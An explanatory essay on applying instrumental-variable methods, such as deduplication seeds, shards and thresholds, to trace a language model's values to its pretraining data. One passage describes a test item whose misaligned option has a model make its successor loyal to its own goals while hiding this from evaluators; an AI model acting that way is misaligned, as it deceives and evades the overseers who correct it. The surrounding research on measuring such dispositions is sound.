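# Instrumental variables for tracing a language model's values to its pretraining data

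## What it means to say that training data caused a model's values

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting the text in a very large collection, piece by piece. The finished model has habits that look like values. For example, it may favour one political position over another, or accept correction from its developers in some situations and resist it in others. Researchers want to know which texts those habits come from. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without certain texts, but hardly anyone can afford to do that for the largest models.

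Economists use instrumental variables for questions like this, where they can't run an experiment. Here, an instrument is something that changes how much of a kind of text goes into a model's training and affects the model's behaviour in no other way. There are many candidates in data preparation, which uses more or less arbitrary cut-offs, such as how similar two documents must be before one counts as a copy, the date a crawler visited a site, and which words trigger a filter. Whether these can serve as instruments for studying a model's values is an open question. One known study has applied an instrument to the training data of deployed models, but it measured how well they recall books. No known study has used the method to measure values.

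### From web pages to a corpus

Most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive, has collected snapshots of websites since 2007, and many developers start from it because running a crawler at that scale is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete public account of the steps after crawling, for a family of models whose developers released all the data and code. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents.

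A web page arrives as code, including menus and footers, and a program called an extractor pulls out the main text. The choice of extractor affects which pages end up in the corpus. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, found that models trained on text from different extractors can score similarly on standard language tests even though the pages that survive the same filters differ substantially.

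The Olmo team next filtered out spam and adult sites by web address, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and finally everything not in English. These filters removed about 85% of the documents, leaving 38.8 billion.

Then deduplication. Exact copies are easy to find, and removing them took the Olmo pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents. (The makers of *CuraWeb* (2026), a more recent corpus, cut 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion with this step alone.) Near-copies are harder. The usual tool is MinHash, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe in detail. They break each document into overlapping runs of five words and apply 112 hash functions, which turn those runs into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.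 Any single number agrees with a probability equal to the overlap s between the two documents (the share of their five-word runs that they have in common), so the chance of catching a pair is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 56% at an overlap of 0.70, 77% at 0.75 and 99% at 0.85. The nominal deduplication threshold here is 75% similarity, but in practice it is a steep slope and not a cliff. Penedo and colleagues keep one document at random from each cluster of copies. The Olmo team checked the actual overlap within each cluster and kept the most recently crawled document, which took them to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages inside documents, and with them 14% of the remaining text.

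The last step is mixing. The Olmo team sorted the web text into 24 topics and 20 bands of quality, trained many very small models on different blends, and used the results to predict the best blend for the large one. The final corpus has 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About 76% is web text, 14% is academic PDFs, 7% is computer code, and the rest is mathematics, research papers and encyclopedias. The best-rated web pages could appear up to seven times and the worst-rated not at all. A model's exposure to a kind of text, meaning how much of it the model trained on, therefore depends on all these steps.

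### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which adjusts the model's parameters to predict each next token in the corpus. It uses the large majority of the computing power. Many developers now end it with a shorter phase called midtraining, which uses more carefully chosen text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, a large share of them from mathematics, code and question-answering. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it.

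Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other, and in reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for answers that pass some check.

Both stages can affect a value, and a small amount of late data can outweigh much more earlier data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of egalitarian rules for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the charter and profit favoured different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit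 reduced this to 13%. In ordinary conversation, however, the two versions endorsed the charter at about the same rate.

The presence or absence of a value in a finished assistant is weak evidence about what the pretraining corpus contained. The effect of post-training also depends on pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines how the final part of the pretraining text changes what the same post-training does to otherwise matched models.

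### Measuring a disposition

A disposition, or value, is a stable tendency in what a model chooses, recommends or favours. Researchers measure it from the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built 4,174 such questions for *Alignment Pretraining*, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design the training of its own successor. The aligned action is to use techniques that make the successor adopt the developers' goals, even though the model's own preferences may then disappear. The misaligned action is to make the successor loyal to the model's goals while ensuring that evaluators see nothing wrong. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action.

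Models are sensitive to trivial features of a question, such as which option comes first. Tice and colleagues therefore asked each question in eight formats (four wordings, each with the options in both orders) and averaged the results. They acknowledge that the test is simple. It records what a model tends to pick in a single exchange, but the relatively small models they trained could not carry out more elaborate kinds of misbehaviour.

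A deeper worry is that a forced choice between two options produces a preference whether or not the model has one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing two values in the abstract, and the models gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. The format also changed how well stated values predicted choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed a neutral answer. When the dilemmas also allowed one, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, partly because so few decisive choices remained. Studies also disagree about how forced choice affects measured values. *GYROval* (2026) reviews some in which it appears to weaken them, others in which it appears to inflate them, and one in which it makes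 little difference.

The causal question is about the difference between two versions of a model. If both answer the same questions in the same format, a distortion that affects them equally cancels out. But training data can also change how a model handles the format, for instance by making it more likely to pick the first option, and that effect does not cancel out. A model's statements can also differ from its actions, as the charter experiment shows. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which borrows its tests from economists who ask people what they would pay for things, includes a check on whether the two match. It also notes that measurements are easy to repeat with a model, although a result still has to hold from one version to the next.

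### The causal question

To claim that a body of text caused a model's score is to claim something about a second model, usually one that nobody has built: the model that the same process would have produced with different text. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, state this in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes that would follow under each possible treatment. They start from a training recipe, ψ, which covers everything a developer controls: the architecture, the data, the random seeds and so on. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe, such as dropping all text about AI. Write y(a) for the outcome with the change and y(∅) for the outcome without it. The effect of the treatment is then

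τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where E stands for the average over whatever random variation remains. In words, it is the expected outcome under the changed recipe minus the expected outcome under the original one. When Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI out of their corpus, for example, the share of misaligned answers on their main set of questions was 31% instead of 45%, which gives an estimated effect of −14 percentage points.

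The ψ in the formula means that the effect is defined for one training recipe. The charter documents had a large effect under one set of fine-tuning examples, but we can't infer from that what their effect would be under a set that differs by 2%. The definition of the treatment also has to include what replaces any removed text. Tice and colleagues' filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, and they filled the gap with repeats drawn from the rest. Their estimate is therefore the effect of replacing text about AI with repeated text about other things. A different replacement could give a different number, and neither would be *the* effect of text about AI.

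For any single training run, only one of the two outcomes ever exists. Producing the other means paying for another run, or for several, since one run on each side cannot separate the effect from chance. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, at a cost that Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million, and it is small by the standards of the leading companies. So researchers approximate the ideal experiment, and each approximation brings its own risks. König and colleagues sort these into four types of validity, which they adapt from the social sciences:

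- An estimate has statistical validity if it lies close to the figure that an unlimited amount of data would give.
- It has internal validity if that figure reflects cause and effect and not mere association.
- It has external validity if the effect also holds for the recipe that matters, such as a much larger model.
- It has construct validity if the treatment and outcome in the study stand for the ones in the question, which is doubtful when, say, a researcher fine-tunes a model on a text to learn what pretraining on it would do.

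### Confounding

Internal validity is the main weakness of studies that only observe existing models. Suppose a researcher compares many models and finds that those trained on more text from technology forums and AI research blogs give more misaligned answers. This correlation alone would not show that the extensive discussion of AI in these sources caused the misaligned answers.

But such sources probably differ from the rest of the corpus in other ways too. They are likely to be more recent and more argumentative in style, and a quality filter may rate them differently. In the Olmo 3 corpus, for example, the encyclopedia text stops in March 2023, the research papers in April 2023 and the web pages in December 2024, so more of one source also means more of one period. The corpus's quality classifier was trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and pages that read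 like a helpful assistant may score higher for that reason alone. No known study measures how far AI-rich sources differ in these ways, so the example is reasoning rather than a finding. Still, any one of these differences could produce the correlation even if the subject matter had no effect.

A little algebra shows where the trouble sits. Let A = 1 for models with high exposure to text about AI and A = 0 for models with low exposure, and let y(1) and y(0) be a model's outcomes under each. Then

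E[y | A=1] − E[y | A=0] = E[y(1) − y(0) | A=1] + ( E[y(0) | A=1] − E[y(0) | A=0] )

The left side is the observed difference between the two groups. The first term on the right is the effect of high exposure on the models that had it. The part in round brackets is the confounding, which is the difference the two groups would have shown even if all the models had had low exposure. Observation alone cannot separate the confounding from the effect. Adding more models of the same kind makes the left side more precise but does not change the confounding.

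König and colleagues give calendar time as a prominent real example of a confounder. Newer models need less computing power to reach a given test score. Better architecture could explain this, but developers have also been tuning their data towards the tests over the same years. In principle, a researcher can adjust for a confounder by comparing only models or sources that match on it. That requires a record of the confounder, and many developers do not disclose what they trained on, even when they release the model.

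Rules that look neutral can also confound, as when a rule for removing copies changes the quality of the corpus. Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all their snapshots at once, starting from the newest, and only a tenth of one snapshot from 2013 survived. They trained one model on the surviving text and another on the discarded text, after removing the copies within it. The model trained on the surviving text did worse, and that text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords.

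Researchers have four main ways to estimate the effect itself. An instrument isolates variation in exposure that comes from something unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, such as an arbitrary cut-off. A comparison within one training run compares texts the model trained on with similar texts it did not train on. Retraining produces the missing second model, usually at a smaller size, with some of the data removed, added or replaced. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's output would change if one training text had counted slightly more or less.

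## How an instrument isolates the effect of data

An instrument avoids confounding by using only part of the variation in exposure, as Angrist and Krueger (2001) explain in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification*. Because the rest is discarded, the estimates are usually less precise than those from an ordinary regression.

Economists first used instruments in the 1920s, to estimate how supply and demand respond to price. They later used them to correct for errors of measurement, and more recently to deal with confounding. A standard example concerns schooling and pay. People who stay in school longer may be more able, and might have earned more anyway. But US states typically make children start school in the autumn of the year they turn six and let them leave at 16, so children born early in the year start older and can leave with less schooling. Angrist and Imbens (1995),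 in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, compare men born in the first and last quarters of the year. Among men born in the 1930s, the first-quarter group had 0.151 fewer years of schooling and earned about 1.35% less per week. Dividing the second number by the first gives a return of 8.9% for each year of school. (An ordinary regression gives 7.0%, which is within the margin of error.)

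### An invented example

The same reasoning applies to training data. In this invented example, a corpus contains one opinionated text on each of 1,000 topics. Through an accident of data preparation, a deduplication rule ran on the texts for half the topics and not on the others. Where it didn't run, half the texts appear once and half appear three times, an average of 2.0 copies. Where it ran, 90% appear once and 10% still appear three times, because their copies differ too much for the rule to catch. The average there is 1.2 copies.

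After training, a researcher questions the model on each topic and gives it a stance score from 0 to 1 for how far its answers favour the text's position. The average score is 0.30 where the rule did not run and 0.26 where it did. Comparing texts that have three copies with texts that have one would probably not isolate the effect of the extra copies, because the texts with three copies are likely to express more popular views, which would also appear in many other training documents.

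Write Z = 1 for topics on which the rule ran and Z = 0 for the others, S for the number of copies and Y for the stance score. Z can serve as an instrument for S under four conditions:

- Relevance: the rule changes the number of copies. Here it removes 0.8 on average.
- Independence: the topics on which the rule ran do not differ from the others in anything else that affects the score, or in how their texts would respond to the rule.
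- Exclusion: the rule affects the score only by changing the number of copies.
- Monotonicity: the rule does not remove copies of some texts while adding copies of others.

Sheth, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *IV Co-Scientist* that researchers can test relevance directly but have to argue for independence and exclusion from knowledge of the case. One observable consequence of monotonicity is that, for any number of copies, the share of texts with at least that many must be no higher where the rule ran than where it did not.

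Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, combine independence and exclusion into one condition, and warn that assigning the instrument at random does not guarantee that the condition holds. One of their examples is the US draft lottery of the Vietnam War, which gave men random numbers by date of birth. Men with low numbers were more likely to serve, so the number can be an instrument for the effect of military service on later earnings. But if some of those men stayed at university to avoid the draft, the lottery would also have changed their earnings through education.

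Angrist (2022), in *Empirical Strategies in Economics*, distinguishes independence, which random assignment ensures, from exclusion, which is the more controversial claim. In a corpus, a developer can ensure independence by choosing at random which texts a rule applies to. Exclusion requires that the rule change only the number of copies, which randomising can't ensure.

Even rainfall can fail as an instrument. Sheth and colleagues recount how researchers used it to study how economic activity affects civil conflict, until critics found reasons to think that rain also affects conflict in other ways. For instance, places where dams protect incomes from the weather have similar levels of conflict to places without dams.

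Data preparation can easily violate monotonicity. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. Which official an applicant gets probably has no effect on how the applicant fares later, so it looks like a good instrument. But monotonicity requires the more lenient official to accept everyone the stricter one would have accepted, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. Lowering the cut-off on a single quality score satisfies monotonicity, since everything that passed before still passes. Switching to a different text extractor does not, because, as Li and colleagues found, a different set of pages then survives the same filters. Refilling the corpus is also a problem. Tice and colleagues replaced the text about AI that they removed with repeats of other text, so their filter lowered exposure to some documents and raised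 it to others.

### The Wald ratio and two-stage least squares

Suppose first that each extra copy adds the same amount, β, to the score. Then Y = α + βS + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the score. The difference between the two groups of topics is

E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = β( E[S | Z=1] − E[S | Z=0] ) + ( E[U | Z=1] − E[U | Z=0] )

Independence and exclusion make the last bracket zero, which leaves

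β = ( E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] ) / ( E[S | Z=1] − E[S | Z=0] )

The numerator, called the reduced form, is the rule's total effect on the score. The denominator, called the first stage, is the rule's effect on the number of copies. With the invented numbers, the ratio is (0.26 − 0.30) / (1.2 − 2.0) = 0.05 per copy. Economists call this the Wald ratio, after a method of fitting straight lines that Wald published in 1940. According to Angrist and Imbens, Durbin was apparently the first to notice, in 1954, that it is an instrumental-variables estimate.

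Two-stage least squares takes more steps to reach the same answer, but it also works with several instruments at once. The researcher first regresses the number of copies on the instrument, which gives a predicted number, Ŝ = 2.0 − 0.8Z, and then regresses the score on this prediction instead of on the actual number. One yes-or-no instrument gives only two predictions, and the line through (2.0, 0.30) and (1.2, 0.26) has a slope of 0.05.

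The researcher can also include control variables in both stages. This helps when independence holds only among similar texts, for instance because the rule ran more often on English texts. Controls and extra instruments can change the estimate. In the schooling example, using all four quarters of birth raises the estimate for men born in the 1930s from 8.9% to 10.3%. It falls back to 8.9% when Angrist and Imbens control for year of birth and let the first stage vary by birth year.

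### The local average treatment effect

An extra copy surely matters more for some texts than for others, so a constant β is too strong an assumption. To see what the ratio measures without it, let D = 1 if a text has three copies and D = 0 if it has one. Write D(1) for what D would be with the rule, D(0) for what it would be without the rule, and y(3) and y(1) for the scores with three copies and with one. Given independence and exclusion,

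E[Y | Z=0] − E[Y | Z=1] = E[ ( y(3) − y(1) ) · ( D(0) − D(1) ) ]

The factor D(0) − D(1) is 1 for texts that the rule cuts from three copies to one and 0 for texts that it leaves unchanged. It would be −1 for any text to which the rule added copies, so the effects of those texts would count with the wrong sign. Angrist and Imbens give an example in which an instrument moves twice as many people into a treatment as out of it, but the effect is twice as large for those it moves out. The two groups cancel, and the average outcome doesn't change even though the treatment has a positive effect on everyone.

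Monotonicity rules this out. The difference in scores is therefore the average effect among the texts that the rule cuts, multiplied by their share, which is 50% − 10% = 40%. Dividing the difference by that share gives 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10. This is the local average treatment effect, the average effect among units whose exposure the instrument changed. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, call these units compliers. The figure is twice the earlier one because it covers two copies. A researcher who recorded only whether a text had duplicates, and described the result as the effect of "a copy", would overstate that effect by a factor of two.

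With more than two levels of exposure, the Wald ratio is a weighted average of the effects of each additional unit. Angrist and Imbens show that the weight on the jth copy is

w(j) = P( S(0) ≥ j > S(1) ) / Σᵢ P( S(0) ≥ i > S(1) )

where S(0) and S(1) are the numbers of copies without and with the rule. In words, a copy gets weight in proportion to how often the rule removes it. Here the second and third copies get a weight of one half each. The first copy gets none, because the rule always leaves one. So the 0.05 per copy tells us nothing about a model that had never seen the text, although that is probably the comparison most people have in mind when they ask where a value came from.

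The estimate also doesn't cover the other 60% of texts. The researcher can't list the compliers, since a text with three copies where the rule didn't run might have escaped the rule anyway. Two valid instruments can therefore give different estimates because they affect different texts. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2026), in *IV-ICL*, instead work with the average effect in the whole population. Without further assumptions, the data give only a range for that average. In the invented example, the range would be 0.6 wide on a score from 0 to 1, even with monotonicity, because only one of the two outcomes is observed for each unaffected text.

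Critics have objected since the 1990s that an effect on a subgroup whose members can't be identified is a poor guide to policy. This matters less to a developer deciding whether to apply the same rule, because the developer cares about exactly the texts the rule would change. The objection is much stronger when the goal is to explain a model's values in general.

### When the rule has an effect of its own

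Now suppose exclusion fails. The rule might also delete comment pages that quote the text at length and agree with it, for example. Let δ be the direct effect of the rule on the score, in addition to its effect through copies. Returning to a constant β per copy, the reduced form is −0.8β + δ, and the Wald ratio becomes

β − δ / 0.8

If the direct effect is −0.02, the true effect of a copy is 0.025, half the ratio's estimate of 0.05. If the direct effect is −0.04, copies have no effect at all. If it is +0.02, because the freed space went to other text that supports the same position, the true effect is 0.075. In every case the researcher observes the same 0.8 and 0.04 and calculates 0.05, however large the sample. A small first stage makes the bias larger. If the rule had removed 0.1 copies on average instead of 0.8, a direct effect of −0.02 would have added 0.2 to the ratio.

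Direct effects on noncompliers, the texts whose number of copies the rule doesn't change, can also bias the estimate. Angrist and colleagues show that if an instrument has direct effects only on noncompliers, the ratio is off by the average direct effect on them, multiplied by the number of noncompliers divided by the number of compliers. In the invented example, that multiplier is 60/40, or 1.5, so if the rule lowered the noncompliers' scores by 0.02, then 0.03 of the estimated 0.10 would be spurious. Jones, in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that direct effects on noncompliers are likely in some common settings. Training data looks like one of them, because a text that keeps all its copies is still used to train the same model as the texts that lost some.

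### One model or many

Each topic in the example has its own score, so a single model supplies 1,000 units. Similarly, *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) can treat 12,916 books as separate units because a model can recall one book and not another. But a general disposition, such as whether a model accepts correction from its developers, has only one value per model rather than a separate value for each document.

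A slightly larger equation shows what follows from this. Let the score on topic j in model m be

Y(j,m) = G(m) + βS(j,m) + U(j,m)

where G(m) is the model's general disposition, which affects its answers on every topic. Suppose that G(m) itself depends on the corpus and rises by γ when the average number of copies across all topics rises by one. The full effect of adding a copy of every text is then β + γ. But when the researcher subtracts the average score of one group of topics from that of the other within the same model, G(m) drops out. The Wald ratio comes to 0.05 whether γ is zero or ten times as large as β. The comparison recovers the effect of a text on answers about its own topic, and misses whatever all the texts together did to the model's character.

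To estimate γ, a researcher needs an instrument that differs between training runs, so the sample size is the number of runs. A deduplication threshold set once for the whole corpus has one value per model, even if it removes billions of documents. Asking each model more questions makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the sample size.

Saved versions of a model from different points in its training also add little to the sample size. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers 18 variants of Pythia, a family of open models, with 154 saved versions of each. That makes 2,772 sets of parameters but only 18 training runs, and the versions within a run share nearly all their history. The saved versions are necessary for the study, which traces how the influence of different kinds of text shifts during training, but the sample size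 for an instrument that acts on whole runs would be 18.

Most comparisons between finished models have few controls. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares seven models on sentences from The Pile, a public training corpus, and its control is one model that did not train on the corpus. The study presents this as a way to separate exposure from other influences. But the models also differ in architecture, other training data and training methods, and one control can't separate the effect of exposure from the effects of all these differences.

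### Who needs an instrument

Developers who control the corpus can usually do better by randomizing the data themselves than by looking for variation that happens to be random. In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model 512 times on 100,000 examples each. For every run, they drew the proportions of five kinds of example at random, without looking at the pool of examples or at earlier results. The exposure itself then satisfies independence, so no instrument is needed. They note that the causal interpretation is weaker if a developer uses earlier results to choose the proportions. They measured the effect of fine-tuning data on test scores. The same logic would apply to the effect of pretraining data on values, but each run would cost much more.

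A developer can also edit the data directly. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) take a model saved partway through pretraining, alter selected documents in the next batch of data, repeat that stretch of training and compare the resulting model with the original.

Even a developer needs an instrument in two situations. One is imperfect compliance, as when patients in a medical trial don't take their assigned pills. Suppose a developer picks texts at random for removal, but some survive as quotations or reworded copies. Comparing the texts that disappeared with those that stayed would reintroduce confounding, because widely discussed texts are the hardest to remove. The developer should instead compare the texts picked for removal with the texts not picked, whether or not they disappeared, and then divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in actual exposure.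 The first comparison, called the reduced form, is enough to estimate the effect of the removal policy itself, and it doesn't need the exclusion assumption.

In the other situation, exposure is mismeasured. Researchers can't read trillions of tokens, so they count proxies. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that a search for documents containing both "Paris" and "France" also finds many that never mention which city is the capital. Counting in a sample adds further noise. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) counts short phrases in 25.7 billion tokens from the training mixture of an earlier Olmo model, and relates the counts to changes over a run of 2,457 billion tokens. The sample is about 1% of the length of the run. If it is random, a phrase that appears 100 times in the full run would appear about once in the sample on average, and more than a third of such phrases wouldn't appear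 at all.

Outsiders can't randomise or retrain, so they have the most to gain from an instrument. But most developers do not disclose their corpora, and without data on exposure an outsider can't estimate the first stage, which is the denominator of the estimate. Jia and Nagaraj get around this because they know which books were in Books3, a collection of pirated books. In principle, the numerator and denominator can come from different sources, since each is a difference between averages. An outsider could measure how a filtering rule changes exposure in an open corpus such as Olmo's and apply the figure to a closed model. This requires the closed model's developer to have used the same rule on similar data, which the outsider would usually have to assume.

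### Correcting errors in measured exposure

Suppose the researcher observes S* = S + e, where e is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true exposure, the instrument and the other causes of the outcome. Statisticians call this classical measurement error. In an ordinary regression it pulls the estimated effect towards zero, by the factor

Var(S) / ( Var(S) + Var(e) )

If the error varies as much as the true exposure, an effect of 0.05 per copy is estimated as 0.025, even without any confounding. The Wald ratio avoids this problem because it uses only group averages. The error averages out within each group of topics, so the first stage is still 0.8 copies, and the error never enters the reduced form. Dong and Millimet (2023) note in *Embrace the Noise* that the instrumental-variables estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the truth as the sample grows, but biased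 in any finite sample. This bias is a much smaller concern with 12,916 books than with 18 training runs.

The correction also fails when the error depends on the instrument. Suppose the researcher counts only exact copies and so misses the reworded ones that got past the rule. The count might fall from 2.0 to 1.0 when the true number falls from 2.0 to 1.2, and the ratio would be 0.04 instead of 0.05. With yes-or-no measures of exposure, the error depends on the true value, because a text that is in the corpus can only be wrongly recorded as absent. If 10% of the texts in the corpus are recorded as absent and 10% of those not in it are recorded as present, the measured first stage shrinks by a fifth and the ratio comes out 25% too large.

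### Machine-learned first stages

The first regression in two-stage least squares is a prediction problem, and machine learning is good at prediction. The temptation is strong with training data, where a researcher could feed thousands of details about each page's crawl and filtering into a neural network and predict its exposure almost perfectly. That would usually be a mistake. Lennon, Rubin and Waddell (2025), in *Machine learning the first stage in 2SLS*, explain why. Write the true exposure as S = Ŝ + R, where Ŝ is the prediction and R is what the prediction misses. The second stage then estimates

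β + β · Cov(R, Ŝ) / Var(Ŝ) + Cov(U, Ŝ) / Var(Ŝ)

When the first stage is an ordinary linear regression, the middle term is zero by construction, and with valid instruments the last term shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A flexible method guarantees neither. If it fits each unit's exposure closely enough, Ŝ becomes a copy of S, including the confounded part that the instrument should filter out, and the result is effectively an ordinary regression. Many machine-learning methods also reduce error by making their predictions less variable, which shrinks the Var(Ŝ) in the denominators and magnifies any bias.

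Flexible methods also need more exclusion restrictions. If the instrument is a page's crawl date, a linear first stage requires that the other causes of the outcome have no linear trend over crawl dates. A method that can pick out individual weeks requires that those causes not differ systematically in any week, and an election could violate that requirement.

Lennon and colleagues tested a range of methods on simulated data with a known effect, once with seven strong instruments and once with 100. Random forests and boosted trees could give estimates further from the true effect than a regression that ignored confounding, and neural networks trained for long enough could reproduce that regression's bias. Two methods did at least as well as standard two-stage least squares. Post-Lasso selects the useful instruments and then proceeds as usual, while principal component analysis compresses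 the instruments into a few combinations. Both keep the first stage linear, so the original exclusion restriction is still enough.

Even a linear first stage can overfit when there are nearly as many instruments as units. With 18 training runs and 17 instruments, it has 18 coefficients for 18 data points and fits them exactly, even if the instruments are pure noise. Fitting the first stage on one half of the data and predicting the other half prevents this overfitting, but it doesn't help if the inputs themselves are confounded. For example, a network given the text of each page may predict very well which pages a filter kept, but it does so using their subject, style and quality, which are the confounders.

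## Deduplication thresholds, crawl dates and filtering rules as instruments

Similarity thresholds and crawl dates are appealing instruments because nobody sets them to make a model more egalitarian or more obedient. They can still violate exclusion, because a single setting can change a model in several ways at once.

Researchers have only recently begun to describe data preparation in causal terms. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, treat choices such as the mix of sources as interventions whose effects researchers can estimate. They cite an instrumental-variable method for preference data, which is used in post-training. For pretraining, they propose models that predict performance from each source's share of the mix.

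### Near-copies and the luck of the hash

MinHash is partly random. Each of its hash functions gives a random-looking value to every five-word run in a document, and MinHash keeps the smallest. Two documents get the same number from a hash function only if the run with the smallest value across both documents appears in each of them. Every distinct run is equally likely to have the smallest value, so the numbers match with probability s, the fraction of the documents' combined distinct runs that appear in both.

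With b groups, or bands, of r numbers each, the chance of catching a pair is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

For FineWeb, b is 14 and r is 8. Penedo and colleagues compare this with RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus whose makers used 450 bands of 20:

| Similarity | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | over 99% |

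RefinedWeb's version comes closer to a sharp cut-off, but it needs 9,000 hash functions instead of 112. Penedo and colleagues chose 112, accepting more uncertainty to reduce computation.

This uncertainty makes deduplication attractive as an instrument. The hash functions depend on a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. At a similarity of 0.70, FineWeb's program catches 56% of pairs, and the seed determines which ones. If two political essays each have one reworded copy that is 0.70 similar to the original, the program may delete one version of the first essay and keep both versions of the second, for reasons unrelated to the essays' opinions. *The Nordic Pile* (2023), which describes a corpus of Nordic languages, notes that because of this randomness it may help to deduplicate the same data more than once.

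No known study has used MinHash's random seed as an instrument, so this argument rests on how the algorithm works, not on empirical results. Among pairs of equal similarity, a researcher would compare topics whose near-copies the program detected with topics whose near-copies it missed. Independence holds because the seed randomly determines which pairs are detected, and monotonicity holds because detecting a pair can only remove text. Exclusion is more plausible than usual because both groups of topics belong to the same corpus and train the same model, so the corpus's size, age and average quality can't explain a difference between them.

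Besides the similarity between two documents, a researcher needs to hold constant how many near-copies each text has. Penedo and colleagues' program also builds clusters, so if A matches C and B matches C, it keeps only one of the three, even if A and B never match each other. A text with many near-copies therefore has many chances to lose some. Such texts are probably more popular, which brings the confounding back. A researcher can correct for this with fairly little compute by running the deduplication program again with, say, 1,000 other seeds, without training anything, and recording how many copies of each text survive on average. The gap between the actual number of surviving copies and this average is due to chance alone and can serve as the instrument. This requires the documents as they stood before deduplication, which few developers release.

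Many pipelines also check the pairs that MinHash finds, which leaves less to chance. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) computed the actual overlap of each pair and required it to exceed 0.8. With an exact check, chance matters only because MinHash may miss a true near-copy. FineWeb's bands would miss 8% of pairs with a similarity of 0.80. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses the same 14 bands of eight but then checks an estimate of the overlap, which has some error because it is based on the same 112 numbers. By the usual formula for sampling error, about one pair in ten would pass at a true similarity of 0.75 and about nine in ten at 0.85. The seed therefore still affects which pairs pass, but over a narrower range of similarities.

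### The luck of the shard

Splitting the corpus also introduces chance. Comparing billions of documents at once takes a lot of memory, so developers often divide them into shards and deduplicate each shard separately. Ettinger and colleagues used 32 shards of about equal size. If a developer assigns documents to 32 shards at random, two near-copies have a 1/32 chance of landing in the same one. Otherwise both stay in the corpus, however similar they are.

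The effect on exposure can be large. *DataComp-LM* (2024) measured what share of documents a further deduplication pass over the whole corpus would remove from two versions of RefinedWeb. It would remove 0% of the official version, which had apparently been deduplicated in one piece, and 45% of a version deduplicated in 16 shards.

Random shards would make a better instrument than the hash seed, because chance affects near-identical pairs as much as borderline ones. But developers don't always split at random. In the final version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately, so a page can appear once for every snapshot that captured it. The number of copies depends on how long the page stayed online and how often the crawler came back, and both probably depend on the page's prominence.

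The number of copies of a document in the corpus can also differ from the number the model trains on. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots, 20 trillion tokens in all. Almost every document appeared only once in a random sample of one billion tokens, but most appeared several times, up to about eight, in a sample of one trillion. To estimate the first stage, a researcher should therefore count copies in the text the model trained on.

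Neither kind of luck helps much with tracing a general disposition. The researcher would need many training runs with different seeds, and the seed would have to change the total amount of some kind of text. It barely changes that total, because chance differences between individual texts average out over a whole subject. If a corpus contains a million near-copy pairs about AI, each with a 56% chance of being caught by deduplication, the share caught would typically vary by only about 0.05 percentage points from seed to seed.

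### Moving the threshold

Changing the deduplication threshold shifts whole categories of text, but it also affects the model's general performance. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 versions of a web corpus, some with deduplication thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and trained more than 2,000 models on them. From curves fitted to the results, they estimate that a threshold of 0.7 needs about a third of the computing power that 0.9 needs to reach the same test loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts new text). Removing only exact copies left 83% of the data but reduced the computing power needed about a hundredfold.

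The threshold therefore strongly affects how capable a model is. If more capable models answer questions about values differently, for instance because they understand the scenarios better, the instrument has a direct effect on the answers. Ardalani and colleagues also keep the most predictable document from each cluster of near-copies, as judged by a language model, so a stricter threshold could shift the corpus towards conventional phrasing.

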